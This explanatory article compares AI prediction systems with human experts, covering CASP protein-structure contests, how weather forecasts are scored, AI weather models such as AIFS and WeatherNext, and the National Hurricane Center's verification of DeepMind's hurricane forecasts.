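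Expert groups can still improve on AI predictions of hard complexes. *Protein-protein interaction prediction in the pre- and post-AlphaFold era*, an evaluation of CAPRI, CASP's sister contest for complexes, found that human predictors still outperformed AI on difficult cases. These predictors use software, as they do in CASP. In CASP's 2024 round, one group had to model a long fibre from the tail of a virus that infects bacteria. AlphaFold3 and ColabFold tend to bend such fibres, but the group knew that they are usually straight, so it predicted the fibre in three overlapping pieces and joined them. But *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* reports that another group's manual work on AlphaFold3's predictions did not significantly improve on the default server.

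In 2024, AlphaFold3 beat every entrant at predicting how small molecules, which include most drugs, bind to proteins. Its median error in placing the molecule was just over 1 Å. Researchers in the field count anything under 2.5 Å as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding what to make next would want 1 Å. Only about half of the predictions were that accurate. The proteins were also well-known drug targets with similar complexes already in the archive, so results on new targets would probably be worse.

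Entrants did badly at predicting how strongly each molecule binds. The best rank correlation with the measured strengths (Kendall's τ) was 0.42. If there are no ties, that means ordering about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Giving entrants the experimental structures did not help, so better structure prediction alone would not have solved the problem.

Prediction has improved much less for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that can also fold into complicated shapes. For the 42 RNA targets in 2024, almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available as a template, and deep learning did no better than older methods. Predictions were usually right about the standard base pairs, which form the double-helical stretches, but did badly on the unusual pairs. In one example, the best prediction included none of the six unusual pairs and added one that does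 not exist. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is a lack of training data, since the archive added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

Many molecules also switch between several shapes, and a single predicted structure can't describe them. Of ten such targets in 2024, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one had an accurate model of a shape that was not already known. In a related test, entrants predicted how water and ions arrange themselves around an RNA molecule. Two laboratories had measured this independently, so the assessors could estimate the highest possible score from how closely the two experiments agreed. The predictions scored well below that. Few other parts of CASP have such a direct estimate of their ceiling.

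### Choosing targets that AI gets wrong

For the 2026 round, the organisers moved the contest towards these weak areas. CASP now has a separate category for immune complexes, and no longer tests outside methods for judging the accuracy of models of single proteins. It still includes single proteins, but concentrates on difficult ones, such as large proteins, membrane proteins and those with few known relatives. Including membrane proteins is a little surprising, because predictions for them were as accurate as for other proteins in the previous three rounds, though there were only 15 cases.

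CASP also told experimenters that if AlphaFold3 can produce a high-quality model of a structure, the structure is probably not hard enough for the contest. If AlphaFold3 struggles with the structure, "we want it." Partway through the season, CASP (2026) had released 35 RNA targets and 31 protein targets, not counting repeat releases with extra information.

The results came out around the conference in Rome that began on 30 November 2026. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (Mao and Yang, 2026) that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for single proteins, on both the combined score and overall structural accuracy, as well as for immune complexes and for protein complexes as a whole. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best of the resulting models.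 Like summed z-scores, these rankings show which team did best, not whether scores have risen since 2024.

The new average scores won't show that either, because the targets have changed. Suppose one round has 80 easy targets, on which the best models average 95, and 20 hard ones, on which they average 60. The overall average is 88. For the next round, the organisers keep only 20 easy targets and find 20 new hard ones. Methods improve, and the average on hard targets rises to 65. The overall average is now 80, eight points lower, although no method got worse.

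Selecting targets by AlphaFold3's failures also makes AlphaFold3 look worse than its rivals. Suppose AlphaFold3 and an equally good system each fail on 10 proteins out of 100, and their failures are unrelated. On the 10 proteins that AlphaFold3 gets wrong, the other system will be right about nine times. In practice the difference would be smaller, because many rivals build on AlphaFold and fail on the same proteins. If experimenters pick targets because AlphaFold3 disagrees with their own structure, they will also pick more cases in which the experimental structure is wrong.

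A better way to compare rounds is to run the same old program on every new set of targets and measure how far the new methods beat it, as weather forecasters do with skill scores. CASP already does something close to this with ColabFold. Yuan and colleagues used it to compare 2022 with 2024 and found that more groups beat it in 2024, although accuracy improved only slightly. ColabFold is not a neutral reference for 2026, because it runs AlphaFold2 and will do poorly on many of the proteins that AlphaFold3 gets wrong. A set of ordinary proteins, newly solved for each round and chosen without looking at any prediction, would show more reliably whether single-protein scores are still rising.

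## How are weather forecasts scored, and whom did AI weather models beat?

CASP has about a hundred new test cases every two years. Weather services can check their forecasts at thousands of places several times a day, so they can detect much smaller differences in accuracy. They compare forecasts with either direct observations, such as thermometer readings and rain gauge totals, or an analysis, which is a computer's estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere on a regular grid. An analysis combines observations with a recent short-range forecast. It covers places with few instruments, such as oceans and deserts, but it has errors of its own.

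### Scoring a single forecast

The most common score is root mean square error (RMSE), the same calculation as the RMSD of protein structures, with degrees or millimetres in place of ångströms:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

On a global grid, evaluators give less weight to points near the poles, where the points are closer together and each represents a smaller area.

Anomaly correlation measures whether a forecast has the right pattern of unusual weather. An anomaly is the difference from the normal value for that place and date. If *f* is the forecast anomaly and *o* the observed one, then:

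anomaly correlation = Σ(*f* × *o*) / √(Σ*f*² × Σ*o*²)

A perfect pattern scores 1, and a forecast unrelated to what happened scores about 0. Here are some invented temperatures in °C:

| Town | Normal for the date | Yesterday | Forecast for today | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| B | 12 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| C | 15 | 16 | 18 | 17 |
| D | 20 | 17 | 18 | 17 |

The forecast is 1°C off in every town, so its RMSE is 1°C. Its anomalies are +3, 0, +3 and −2, and the observed anomalies are +4, −1, +2 and −3, so the anomaly correlation is 24 / √(22 × 30) = 0.93. Doubling the forecast anomalies would leave the correlation at 0.93 but raise the RMSE to 2.3°C. Anomaly correlation therefore doesn't measure whether a forecast with the right pattern exaggerates it.

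The table also includes two simple reference forecasts. Climatology predicts the normal value for the date, and persistence predicts that the weather will stay as it is. Their RMSEs here are 2.7°C for climatology and 1.9°C for persistence, so the skill formula gives the real forecast 63% against climatology and 47% against persistence. Persistence is hard to beat an hour ahead but usually does worse than climatology a week ahead. CLIPER5, the reference for hurricane tracks, combines the two, and Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls this kind of reference the "no-skill" benchmark.

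### Scoring an ensemble

Small errors in the estimate of today's weather grow as a forecast runs forward, so weather services run many forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. The set of forecasts is called an ensemble, and each forecast is a member. If 30 of 50 members show rain in Paris on Friday, the ensemble gives a 60% chance of rain.

The usual score for an ensemble is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better:

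CRPS = average distance of the members from the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

The second average covers every pairing of members, including each member with itself. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 15°C:

| Members | Average distance from the outcome | Half the average distance between members | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 13, 13 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 13, 15, 17 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
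| 5, 15, 25 | 6.67 | 4.44 | 2.22 |

The first ensemble is overconfident and the last is too vague, and both score much worse than the middle one. Because of the second term, the best expected score comes from an ensemble that matches the real probabilities. Without that term, a forecaster would do best by giving every member the same middle value, however uncertain the weather was. Small ensembles also need a correction for their size, which this example leaves out. For a single forecast, CRPS is the absolute error. CRPS also equals the Brier score for the probability of staying below a threshold, added up over every possible threshold, such as 10°C or 11°C.

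### What forecasters add to computer models

In the first half of the twentieth century, forecasters drew weather maps by hand and judged from experience how the patterns would move. A team in the United States ran the first successful computer forecasts in 1950, and the country began issuing them routinely in 1955. These forecasts came from numerical models, which divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature and moisture will change. Over the following decades, the models became better than unaided forecasters at predicting large-scale weather patterns, and forecasters increasingly started from the computer's forecast and corrected it.

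Statistical methods then took over some of the correcting. If a model is always 2°C too warm in a certain valley, a formula can subtract the 2°C. Model output statistics (MOS) derives such corrections by relating a model's past forecasts to local observations. Baars, Mass and Albright's *Performance of National Weather Service Forecasts versus Model Output Statistics* cites a 1997 study in which an average of MOS forecasts from several models did particularly well against people in forecasting contests.

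The US Weather Prediction Center has one of the longest records of what its forecasters add to computer forecasts. Novak, Bailey and colleagues analysed that record in 2014 in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*. For rain, they used the threat score, which divides the area where forecasters correctly predicted heavy rain by the total area where heavy rain was predicted or fell. Suppose forecasters predict an inch of rain in 75 grid squares and an inch falls in 75, with 30 squares in common. Together these cover 120 squares, so the threat score is 30 / 120 = 0.25.

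The main US global model, the GFS, scored 0.14 in 1993 and 0.25 in 2012 on forecasts of an inch of rain within a day. The forecasters beat it and another US model by 20–40% over those two decades, and beat the European model by 5–15% in 2008–2012. Novak and colleagues estimated that the GFS would need about 13 years to reach the forecasters' then-current score. A 2001 analysis had put the lag at 14 years, so the forecasters, who used the models, had improved about as fast as the models.

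However, the forecasters had no clear lead over the best automated product, a statistically corrected ensemble of several models that was available an hour before they issued their own forecast. In 2012 the two did equally well at forecasting an inch of rain, and also three inches, where one might expect experience to matter more. For maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead, the corrected European ensemble was significantly better than the forecasters, who had beaten the uncorrected version.

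Forecasters seemed to know when to change a formula's forecast. When they changed a MOS temperature by at least 8°F (4.4°C), they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15% on average. Small changes reduced it by about 5%. But MOS was a weaker baseline than the corrected ensembles, so it is unclear whether forecasters could have improved on those too.

Later evidence is patchier. A few years afterwards, Ruth, Myrick and Peroutka reported in *Developing the National Blend of Models for National Weather Service Operations* that an automated blend of models generally outperformed the forecasts that US forecasters issued. They scored the forecasts against the same analysis they had used to tune the blend, which gave the blend an advantage. Stovern, Mahoney and colleagues (2026) found in *An Evaluation of Extreme Precipitation Forecasts at the Weather Prediction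 Center* that the center's forecasts of extreme rain improved between 2012 and 2024, but that those for inland summer storms rarely had skill beyond the first day. These results don't separate the forecasters' contribution from that of better models. The center's *WPC Verification* page charts the forecasters' lead over numerical models up to 2024.

### How AI weather models work

A numerical model calculates the next state of the atmosphere from physical equations, while an AI weather model learns to predict it from examples. Most of the examples come from ERA5, a reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Researchers make a reanalysis by running one modern analysis system over decades of old observations, which gives a consistent global record of past weather.

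In training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one or two moments and predicts the state some hours later. A program compares the prediction with the reanalysis and adjusts the network to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can start from today's analysis, predict the weather six hours ahead, and then use that prediction to predict the next six hours, and so on. A 15-day forecast takes 60 such steps.

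AI weather models take a lot of computation to train but little to run. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Lee, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's GraphCast (2023) produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. It beat HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast at the time, on more than 90% of 1,380 targets, such as temperature at a certain height five days ahead. Many targets are nearly duplicates, because a model that predicts temperature well five days ahead will usually do well at five and a half. The percentage also doesn't measure how much GraphCast won by.

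AI models still depend on physics-based systems for their training data and usually for their starting point. In 2026, ECMWF prepared a major update to its physics-based system that changed the analysis. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that when ECMWF's existing AI model started from the new analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. ECMWF had to train the model further on the new data.

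### Why squared error rewards blurred forecasts

GraphCast and other early AI models trained on squared error, which RMSE also uses. This can make a forecast score better by making it less realistic. Suppose that 20 mm of rain will fall on either town A or town B, with equal probability, and none on the other. The table gives the expected scores, averaged over the two towns:

| Forecast | Mean squared error | CRPS |
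|---|---|---|
| 20 mm in A, none in B | 200 | 10 |
| 10 mm in both towns | 100 | 10 |
| Ensemble: half the members have 20 mm in A only, half in B only | 100 (for the ensemble's average) | 5 |

Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, and each is equally likely to be hit. Forecasting 10 mm in both towns gives a lower expected squared error than picking one town, even though that outcome is impossible. A network trained on squared error therefore learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Further ahead there are more possibilities, so the average becomes smoother, with weaker storms and lower peaks.

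Moving a forecast towards climatology can reduce its RMSE without adding any information about the weather. Suppose the forecast anomalies and the real ones both have variance σ², and the correlation between them is *r*. The forecast's mean squared error is then 2(1 − *r*)σ². Multiplying every forecast anomaly by *r* lowers this to (1 − *r*²)σ². At *r* = 0.6, often considered the lowest useful anomaly correlation, this reduces RMSE by 11%. At *r* = 0.95, typical of a good forecast a few days ahead, it reduces RMSE by only 1.3%.

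Smoothing alone could therefore explain an AI model's 10% lead in RMSE at long range, but is unlikely to at short range. Anomaly correlation partly avoids this problem, because multiplying every anomaly by the same number does not change the score. But smoothing away only the small, unpredictable features can still raise it.

Global averages can also hide poor forecasts of rare events. Lee describes a study from May 2026 in which HRES consistently beat GraphCast and two other AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. Smoothing may be part of the reason. Another may be that the models had few examples of such extremes to learn from, and none of the records set after their training.

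### From GenCast to WeatherNext 3

Google DeepMind's GenCast (2024) produces an ensemble of forecasts, so it can represent several sharp possibilities instead of one blurred average. It generates a forecast by refining random noise over many passes through the network. Lee reports that GenCast beat ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, on 97.2% of 1,320 targets.

ECMWF built its own AI model, AIFS. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) report in *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that the version producing a single forecast went into full operation in February 2025. An ensemble version, AIFS ENS, followed later that year. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that it adds random noise inside the network to make the ensemble members differ, and that its training minimises CRPS instead of squared error. Each forecast step needs only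 one pass through the network, so AIFS ENS requires much less computation to run than a model like GenCast.

AIFS ENS improved on ENS by up to 25% for conditions well above the ground. It was also better for temperature near the ground at all forecast ranges, and for daily rainfall in the first half of the forecast. ENS was better for wind near the ground and for temperature at around 16 km altitude. In the first days of the forecast, AIFS ENS could look worse than ENS when Lang and Magnusson scored them against ECMWF's analysis, but not when they scored them against measurements from weather stations and balloons. ECMWF makes that analysis with the same physics-based model that produces ENS, which may have favoured ENS.

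The two ensembles also differed on individual events. In April 2025 a storm dropped up to 446 mm of rain in a day on parts of the southern Alps. Both ensembles underestimated the highest totals, AIFS ENS by more, perhaps because its grid points are about 30 km apart, compared with 9 km for ENS. During a heatwave in France two weeks later, AIFS ENS came closer to the observed temperatures than ENS did.

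Other weather services and companies now run AI models. The German weather service's model has been fully operational since March 2026, according to *AICON* (2026). Google began running WeatherNext 2, which also trains on CRPS, in October 2025, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) announced the release of its code and weights in August 2026. ECMWF upgraded AIFS in May 2026, and Clare and colleagues report errors in wave height about 10% lower than those of the latest physics-based model. The upgrade also made vertical air motion more realistic in the single-forecast version, but this did not directly improve its scores.

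WeatherNext 3, which Google introduced in September 2026, produces 64 forecasts for the next 15 days and updates them every hour with new satellite images. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (*WeatherNext 3*, 2026) trained it on data up to the end of 2023 and tested it on 2024. For weather above the ground, its CRPS was about 5% lower than that of WeatherNext 2, which means it can forecast about six hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Historically, that range has grown by about a day per decade, so a gain of six hours in little more than a year is fast.

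Rasp and colleagues also compared a later version with ECMWF's upgraded AIFS ENS, using the forecasts both systems issued between 1 July and 11 August 2026. WeatherNext 3 was about 10% better above the ground in the first week. Six weeks in a single season is a small sample, but the comparison tested two current AI systems under operational conditions.

The results for rain depended heavily on the choice of ground truth. WeatherNext 3 reduced CRPS by up to 60% when scored against satellite-based estimates, 30% against US radar and 10% against rain gauges. Its training data included the satellite estimates, so they were not an independent test. The gauge figure is for 24-hour totals and the others are for six-hour totals, which makes the comparison less exact.

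Training on CRPS reduces blurring, but WeatherNext 3's training calculates CRPS separately for each place and time, so the score does not penalize impossible combinations of weather in different places. In the example of the two towns, suppose half the ensemble's members have 20 mm in both towns and half have none in either. The ensemble has the right probabilities for each town, so it also scores 5, even though every member shows an impossible outcome. Someone who needs the total rainfall in a river basin would get a misleading forecast.

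WeatherNext 3 has some errors of this kind. Individual members contain hexagonal patterns that match the network's internal grid. In one type of output, a member can also be too warm or too cold across the whole world, then jump to a different bias six hours later. Rasp and colleagues checked whether this spoiled forecasts of average and maximum rainfall over larger areas and found no systematic decline in skill. The problem may therefore be small for many uses, but the main score can't detect it.

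ECMWF has two other new AI forecasting systems. One now makes real-time forecasts directly from observations, without an analysis (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The other makes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell, *AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

### Did AI beat the forecasters?

In these comparisons, AI leads the best physics-based models on most global measures. All the opponents were computer models, so the results do not directly show how AI compares with a human forecaster, who can look at several models, correct their known faults and now consult AI forecasts as well.

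The Weather Prediction Center's forecasters beat the raw European ensemble on temperature, but the same ensemble beat them at longer range after a statistical correction. An AI model that beats a raw physics-based model may therefore have a smaller lead, or none, over the corrected forecasts that people receive.

For temperature, WeatherNext 3's CRPS was up to 40% lower than that of ENS at weather stations not used in its training. Much of that gain may come from the kind of local correction that weather services have applied to their models for decades. WeatherNext 3 had learned from thousands of other stations how local temperatures differ from the analysis, while ENS received only a simple adjustment for altitude. For wind, where WeatherNext 3 had not trained on station readings, the gain was about 5%, though noise in wind measurements also limits the possible gain.

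A fair test for everyday weather would need to compare an AI system with both human forecasters and the best corrected ensemble. Hurricane forecasting already comes close, because the National Hurricane Center scores AI models and its own specialists on the same storms.

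## Does AI predict hurricanes better than the specialists who issue the official forecast?

The National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in its real-time forecasting in 2025. That season, Google DeepMind's model predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the official forecast at most time ranges, but it did not predict their strength more accurately.

### How the NHC scores a forecast

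Every six hours, a specialist forecasts the position of a storm's centre and the storm's highest sustained wind speed at eight times from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, the NHC compares each forecast with the best track, its smoothed reconstruction of the storm's position and wind speed over time. Track error is the distance between the forecast and best-track centres, in nautical miles (1.85 km each). Intensity error is the size of the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, in knots (nautical miles per hour), whether the forecast was too high or too low.

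The no-skill baseline for tracks is CLIPER5. For intensity, the NHC uses a similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, which bases its forecast on past storms and the current storm's recent behaviour, and lowers the predicted intensity when the storm crosses land.

When the NHC compares several forecasts, it uses only the cycles for which all of them are available, which changes the averages a little. The official five-day track error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 162 miles over the whole season but 168.5 miles over the cycles shared with the models.

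Forecasts also have to be ready in time. A specialist who starts from conditions at 12:00 UTC publishes at 15:00, but the main US global model's 12:00 run arrives at about 16:00. The NHC therefore shifts the model's previous run to match the storm's current position. DeepMind's model appears in the tables as GDMI, and the final "I" normally marks a forecast adjusted this way. If it does here, the AI forecasts started from slightly older data than the specialists had.

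### Track errors in 2025

DeepMind's model produces an ensemble, and the NHC scores the ensemble's average. Cangialosi and colleagues give these average track errors, in nautical miles:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Cases | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 193 | 18.0 | 18.3 | 180 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 170 | 27.3 | 27.5 | 157 |
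| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 135 | 41.1 | 38.7 | 116 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 103 | 52.6 | 45.3 | 87 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 78 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 66 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 59 | 111.9 | 87.3 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind's errors were 15–18% smaller than those of the official forecast from one to three days ahead, only slightly smaller at four days, and slightly larger at five. In the eastern Pacific, the errors were about the same for the first day and a half. DeepMind's were smaller after that, by 27% at four days.

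Cangialosi and colleagues describe DeepMind's lead in the Atlantic as slight, and it looks slight on their charts of skill. At 72 hours, the baseline, CLIPER5, missed by 293.5 nautical miles on average, so DeepMind's skill was (293.5 − 66.5) / 293.5 = 77%, and the official forecast's was (293.5 − 81.4) / 293.5 = 72%. Despite this gap of only five percentage points, DeepMind's average error was 18% smaller than the official forecast's, a difference of about 28 km. Because skill divides every error by the baseline's much larger one, good forecasts have similar scores near the top of the scale.

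The specialists were strong opponents. At 72 hours in the Atlantic, they beat every other model in the comparison, including HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their biases (87.4 miles of error), and the main US global model (128.6 miles). In the eastern Pacific, they had their most accurate season on record from one to five days ahead. The storms there were somewhat easier to forecast than usual, which helped both the specialists and the AI.

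Wallace Hogsett, then the NHC's science and operations officer, said in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is the most skilful and consistent, and better than any individual model. The NHC's comparison of its track forecasts with conventional models over 2023–25 fits this claim, but in its 2025 tables an individual model had a smaller track error than the official forecast at most ranges.

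### How much can one season show?

The five-day averages in the Atlantic come from 59 cases. DeepMind's forecasts were missing for the first two of the season's 13 named storms, so the cases come from at most 11 storms, and probably far fewer. A forecast counts only if the storm is a tropical cyclone both when the specialist issues the forecast and five days later. A storm that lasts eight days supplies about 12 cases, so five such storms could supply all 59.

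Successive forecasts of one storm are also similar. If a model misjudges the winds that steer a storm, its next forecast, made six hours later from nearly the same weather, will probably be wrong in the same direction, so the 12 cases contain much less information than 12 separate storms would.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much less. If each storm supplies *m* cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between two cases from the same storm, then:

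effective number of cases = total number of cases / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Suppose there are 12 cases from each of five storms, and the correlation between cases from the same storm, *ρ*, is 0.5. The effective number of independent cases is then 60 / (1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 9, and the margin of error is about two and a half times as wide as it would be for 60 independent cases. The real correlation may be higher or lower. The NHC's tables do not include margins of error.

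A single storm can determine the result of a close comparison. If one storm supplied 15 of the 59 cases and the official forecasts for it had errors 100 miles larger than DeepMind's, that alone would add about 25 miles to the average official error. The actual difference at five days was less than 5 miles, so the two were about equally accurate. In 2025, the NHC's track errors were generally low for strong hurricanes such as Erin and Melissa, and much larger for Imelda and Fernand.

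The larger differences are harder to dismiss, partly because they appear in two oceans with different storms. If we pool the two regions, weighted by number of cases, DeepMind's track error was smaller at all eight time ranges, by 1% at 12 hours, 17% at 72 hours and 6% at 120 hours. But the lead was largest at different ranges in the two regions, and with so few storms it is hard to know whether that pattern will last.

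### Intensity

The average intensity errors for 2025, in knots, were more favourable to the specialists:

| Hours ahead | Atlantic: official | Atlantic: DeepMind | Eastern Pacific: official | Eastern Pacific: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| 24 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 7.9 | 8.6 |
| 48 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 11.5 |
| 72 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| 96 | 17.2 | 17.3 | 14.5 | 15.9 |
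| 120 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

In the Atlantic, DeepMind and the specialists were about equally accurate, except at 12 hours, where the specialists were better. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's errors were larger than the specialists' at every range, by 8–27%. These samples have the same weaknesses as the track samples, so confirming the eastern Pacific result also requires more seasons.

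DeepMind's model was still remarkably good at forecasting intensity for an AI weather model. A hurricane's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which global models represent well, but its strength depends on small-scale processes around its core. Forecasters have therefore relied on specialised models with much finer grids to predict intensity. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that AI weather models persistently underestimate the strength of storms. ECMWF's AI model forecast tracks well in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than climatology, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). A simple correction introduced in August 2026 cut the model's intensity error to a third in tests on the 2025 season's storms. The correction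 does not yet apply to the ensemble version, which forecasters rely on more.

### Rapid intensification

The NHC defines rapid intensification as an increase of at least 30 knots in a storm's highest winds within 24 hours. It is among the most dangerous things a storm can do near land, because people may have prepared for a much weaker storm. It was common in the Atlantic in 2025, with 23 episodes, which helps explain why errors in the official intensity forecasts there were up to 50% larger than in the previous five years.

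Cangialosi and colleagues score these forecasts with the critical success index. Like the threat score for heavy rain, it divides the number of events correctly predicted by the number that were predicted or occurred. Correct predictions that a storm will not intensify rapidly do not count toward the score.

Over 2023–25, the specialists detected a larger share of these episodes than the models did, and had a higher index, in both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This mainly shows that the specialists beat conventional models rather than AI, because Cangialosi and colleagues do not name DeepMind's model in this comparison, and that model supplied real-time forecasts in only one of the three seasons.

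The choice of storms may also favor forecasters or models that often predict rapid intensification, because the comparison covers only storms that did intensify rapidly at some point and leaves out false alarms about storms that never did. In a separate comparison, which included every case where rapid intensification was happening or forecast, the specialists again had smaller errors than the models at nearly all forecast ranges in the Atlantic, but some models did better than the specialists beyond 36 hours in the eastern Pacific.

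The best-known example of an AI model predicting rapid intensification is Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the highest category. Google DeepMind credits its model with predicting the intensification and the landfall, and with helping the NHC warn people early. Hogsett agreed that the AI models had identified Melissa's likely path and strength very early, but added that conventional models did better on some other storms. We would need to compare DeepMind's model with the specialists on the same cases, including false alarms, to know which is better at predicting rapid intensification.

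The specialists also forecast how far a storm's strong winds extend from its centre. Over 2023–25 they did this better than a combination of conventional models. DeepMind reports that its model beats other models on the same measure, but neither result compares its model directly with the specialists.

### The WeatherNext cyclone paper

In August 2026 DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on WeatherNext Cyclones, the model it had run during the 2025 season. DeepMind trained it simultaneously on nearly 20 terabytes of global weather data and a historical database of almost 5,000 storms. The model could therefore learn a storm's strength from the storm records as well as from weather maps too coarse to show the core properly. That may partly explain why it predicted intensity so much better than ECMWF's AI model.

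The model needs weather data only on a grid with points 28 km apart, and a smaller version that uses a 111 km grid also performs well. This contradicts the usual view that good intensity forecasts require very fine grids. DeepMind acknowledges that it does not fully understand how the model forecasts intensity so accurately at this resolution.

On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's forecasts were on average as accurate as those other leading models made a day later, so its three-day forecasts were about as good as their two-day forecasts. DeepMind equates this to a decade of progress at the usual rate. The comparison was with computer models, such as ECMWF's ensemble for tracks and a specialised US hurricane model for intensity, rather than with the official forecast. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's lead over the official track forecast was a little under half a day. Its three-day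 track error was 66.5 miles, compared with the specialists' 62.2 miles at 60 hours and 49.2 miles at two days.

The paper's co-authors include Cangialosi and Martinez, who also worked on the NHC's verification report, Hogsett, and James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled preliminary scores for 2026. The people measuring the model's lead have therefore often worked with DeepMind. This probably matters little for the main averages, because anyone with the forecasts and the best tracks can recalculate them, and because NHC staff also have a reason to want their own forecast to do well. It could matter more when choosing which comparisons to publish.

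For 2026, DeepMind increased the ensemble from 50 forecasts to 1,000. The extra forecasts improve the average only slightly, but they help reveal unlikely dangers. If the model gives a scenario a 1% chance, an ensemble of 50 will miss it about 60% of the time (0.99^50), while an ensemble of 1,000 will almost always include it. Average track error barely reflects this benefit.

### The 2026 season

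Franklin's figures up to 6 September 2026 covered the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. Local 10 reports that DeepMind's track errors were smaller than the official forecast's, by as much as 30% at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the specialists', and HCCA's were more accurate than both.

The 30% lead is larger than either five-day result from 2025, but most of the difference may be due to where the storms were. The Atlantic season was unusually quiet, with ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The hurricane, Isaias, did not reach that strength until 7 October. The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and eight major hurricanes, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026). Five-day cases come from long-lived storms, so most of them were probably in the Pacific, where DeepMind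 already led by 22% at five days in 2025. The new figures are therefore better evidence of a long-range lead in the Pacific than in the Atlantic.

Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes an analysis by HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded after leaving the NHC. It found that three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the main European and US physics-based ensembles predicted landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

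HurriLab ranked the ensembles with the fair energy score, which applies the idea behind CRPS to positions on a map and corrects for ensemble size. DeepMind's models came first, followed by the European and US AI ensembles, and the physics-based ensembles were far behind. The ranking covered only one storm and did not include the official forecast.

As of mid-October, DeepMind's track forecasts for the season were still more accurate overall than the official ones in both oceans. These figures are preliminary and may change once the NHC finishes the best tracks. The NHC published its report on the 2025 season at the end of March 2026.

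### Steady forecasts

Specialists also try to keep a forecast from jumping around. If a city starts to evacuate, then hears that the storm is heading elsewhere, then hears six hours later that it is coming after all, people may lose time and trust. Average error does not measure this. In the following invented example, two forecasters predict where a storm will cross the coast. The numbers are kilometres east (+) or west (−) of the place where it eventually does:

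| Hours before landfall | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | +40 | +70 |
| 66 | −40 | +50 |
| 60 | +40 | +30 |
| 54 | −40 | +10 |

A and B both have an average error of 40 km, but A's forecast moves by 80 km each time and B's by 20 km, so B's forecasts are much easier to act on.

Forecasts can be made steadier without becoming less accurate. Averaging each of A's forecasts with the one before it would have given exactly the right place. But B's forecasts moved west every time, and someone who noticed the trend could have moved further west sooner. If B was deliberately waiting to see whether the change would last, B gave up some accuracy for steadiness. NHC specialists knowingly do this, according to Local 10.

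Hurricane Lowell, for example, brushed Hawaii's westernmost islands in September 2026, and its expected path shifted well to the east in the last three days. DeepMind's track errors were substantially smaller on average than the official ones. But its forecasts of where the storm would be at its closest approach swung back and forth, while the official ones moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track faster.

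Over 2023–25, the official four- and five-day forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of any of the five models and model combinations that Cangialosi and colleagues compared with them. DeepMind's model was not among the five, and Lowell alone is not enough to tell whether its forecasts generally change more than the official ones. Hogsett was impressed by how consistent the AI models were for Isaias.

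Some of DeepMind's lead in track forecasting may therefore reflect the specialists' choice to change their forecasts slowly, and the published averages do not show how much. Researchers could estimate this by smoothing DeepMind's successive forecasts until they are as steady as the official ones and comparing the errors again.

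## How much further can weather forecasts improve?

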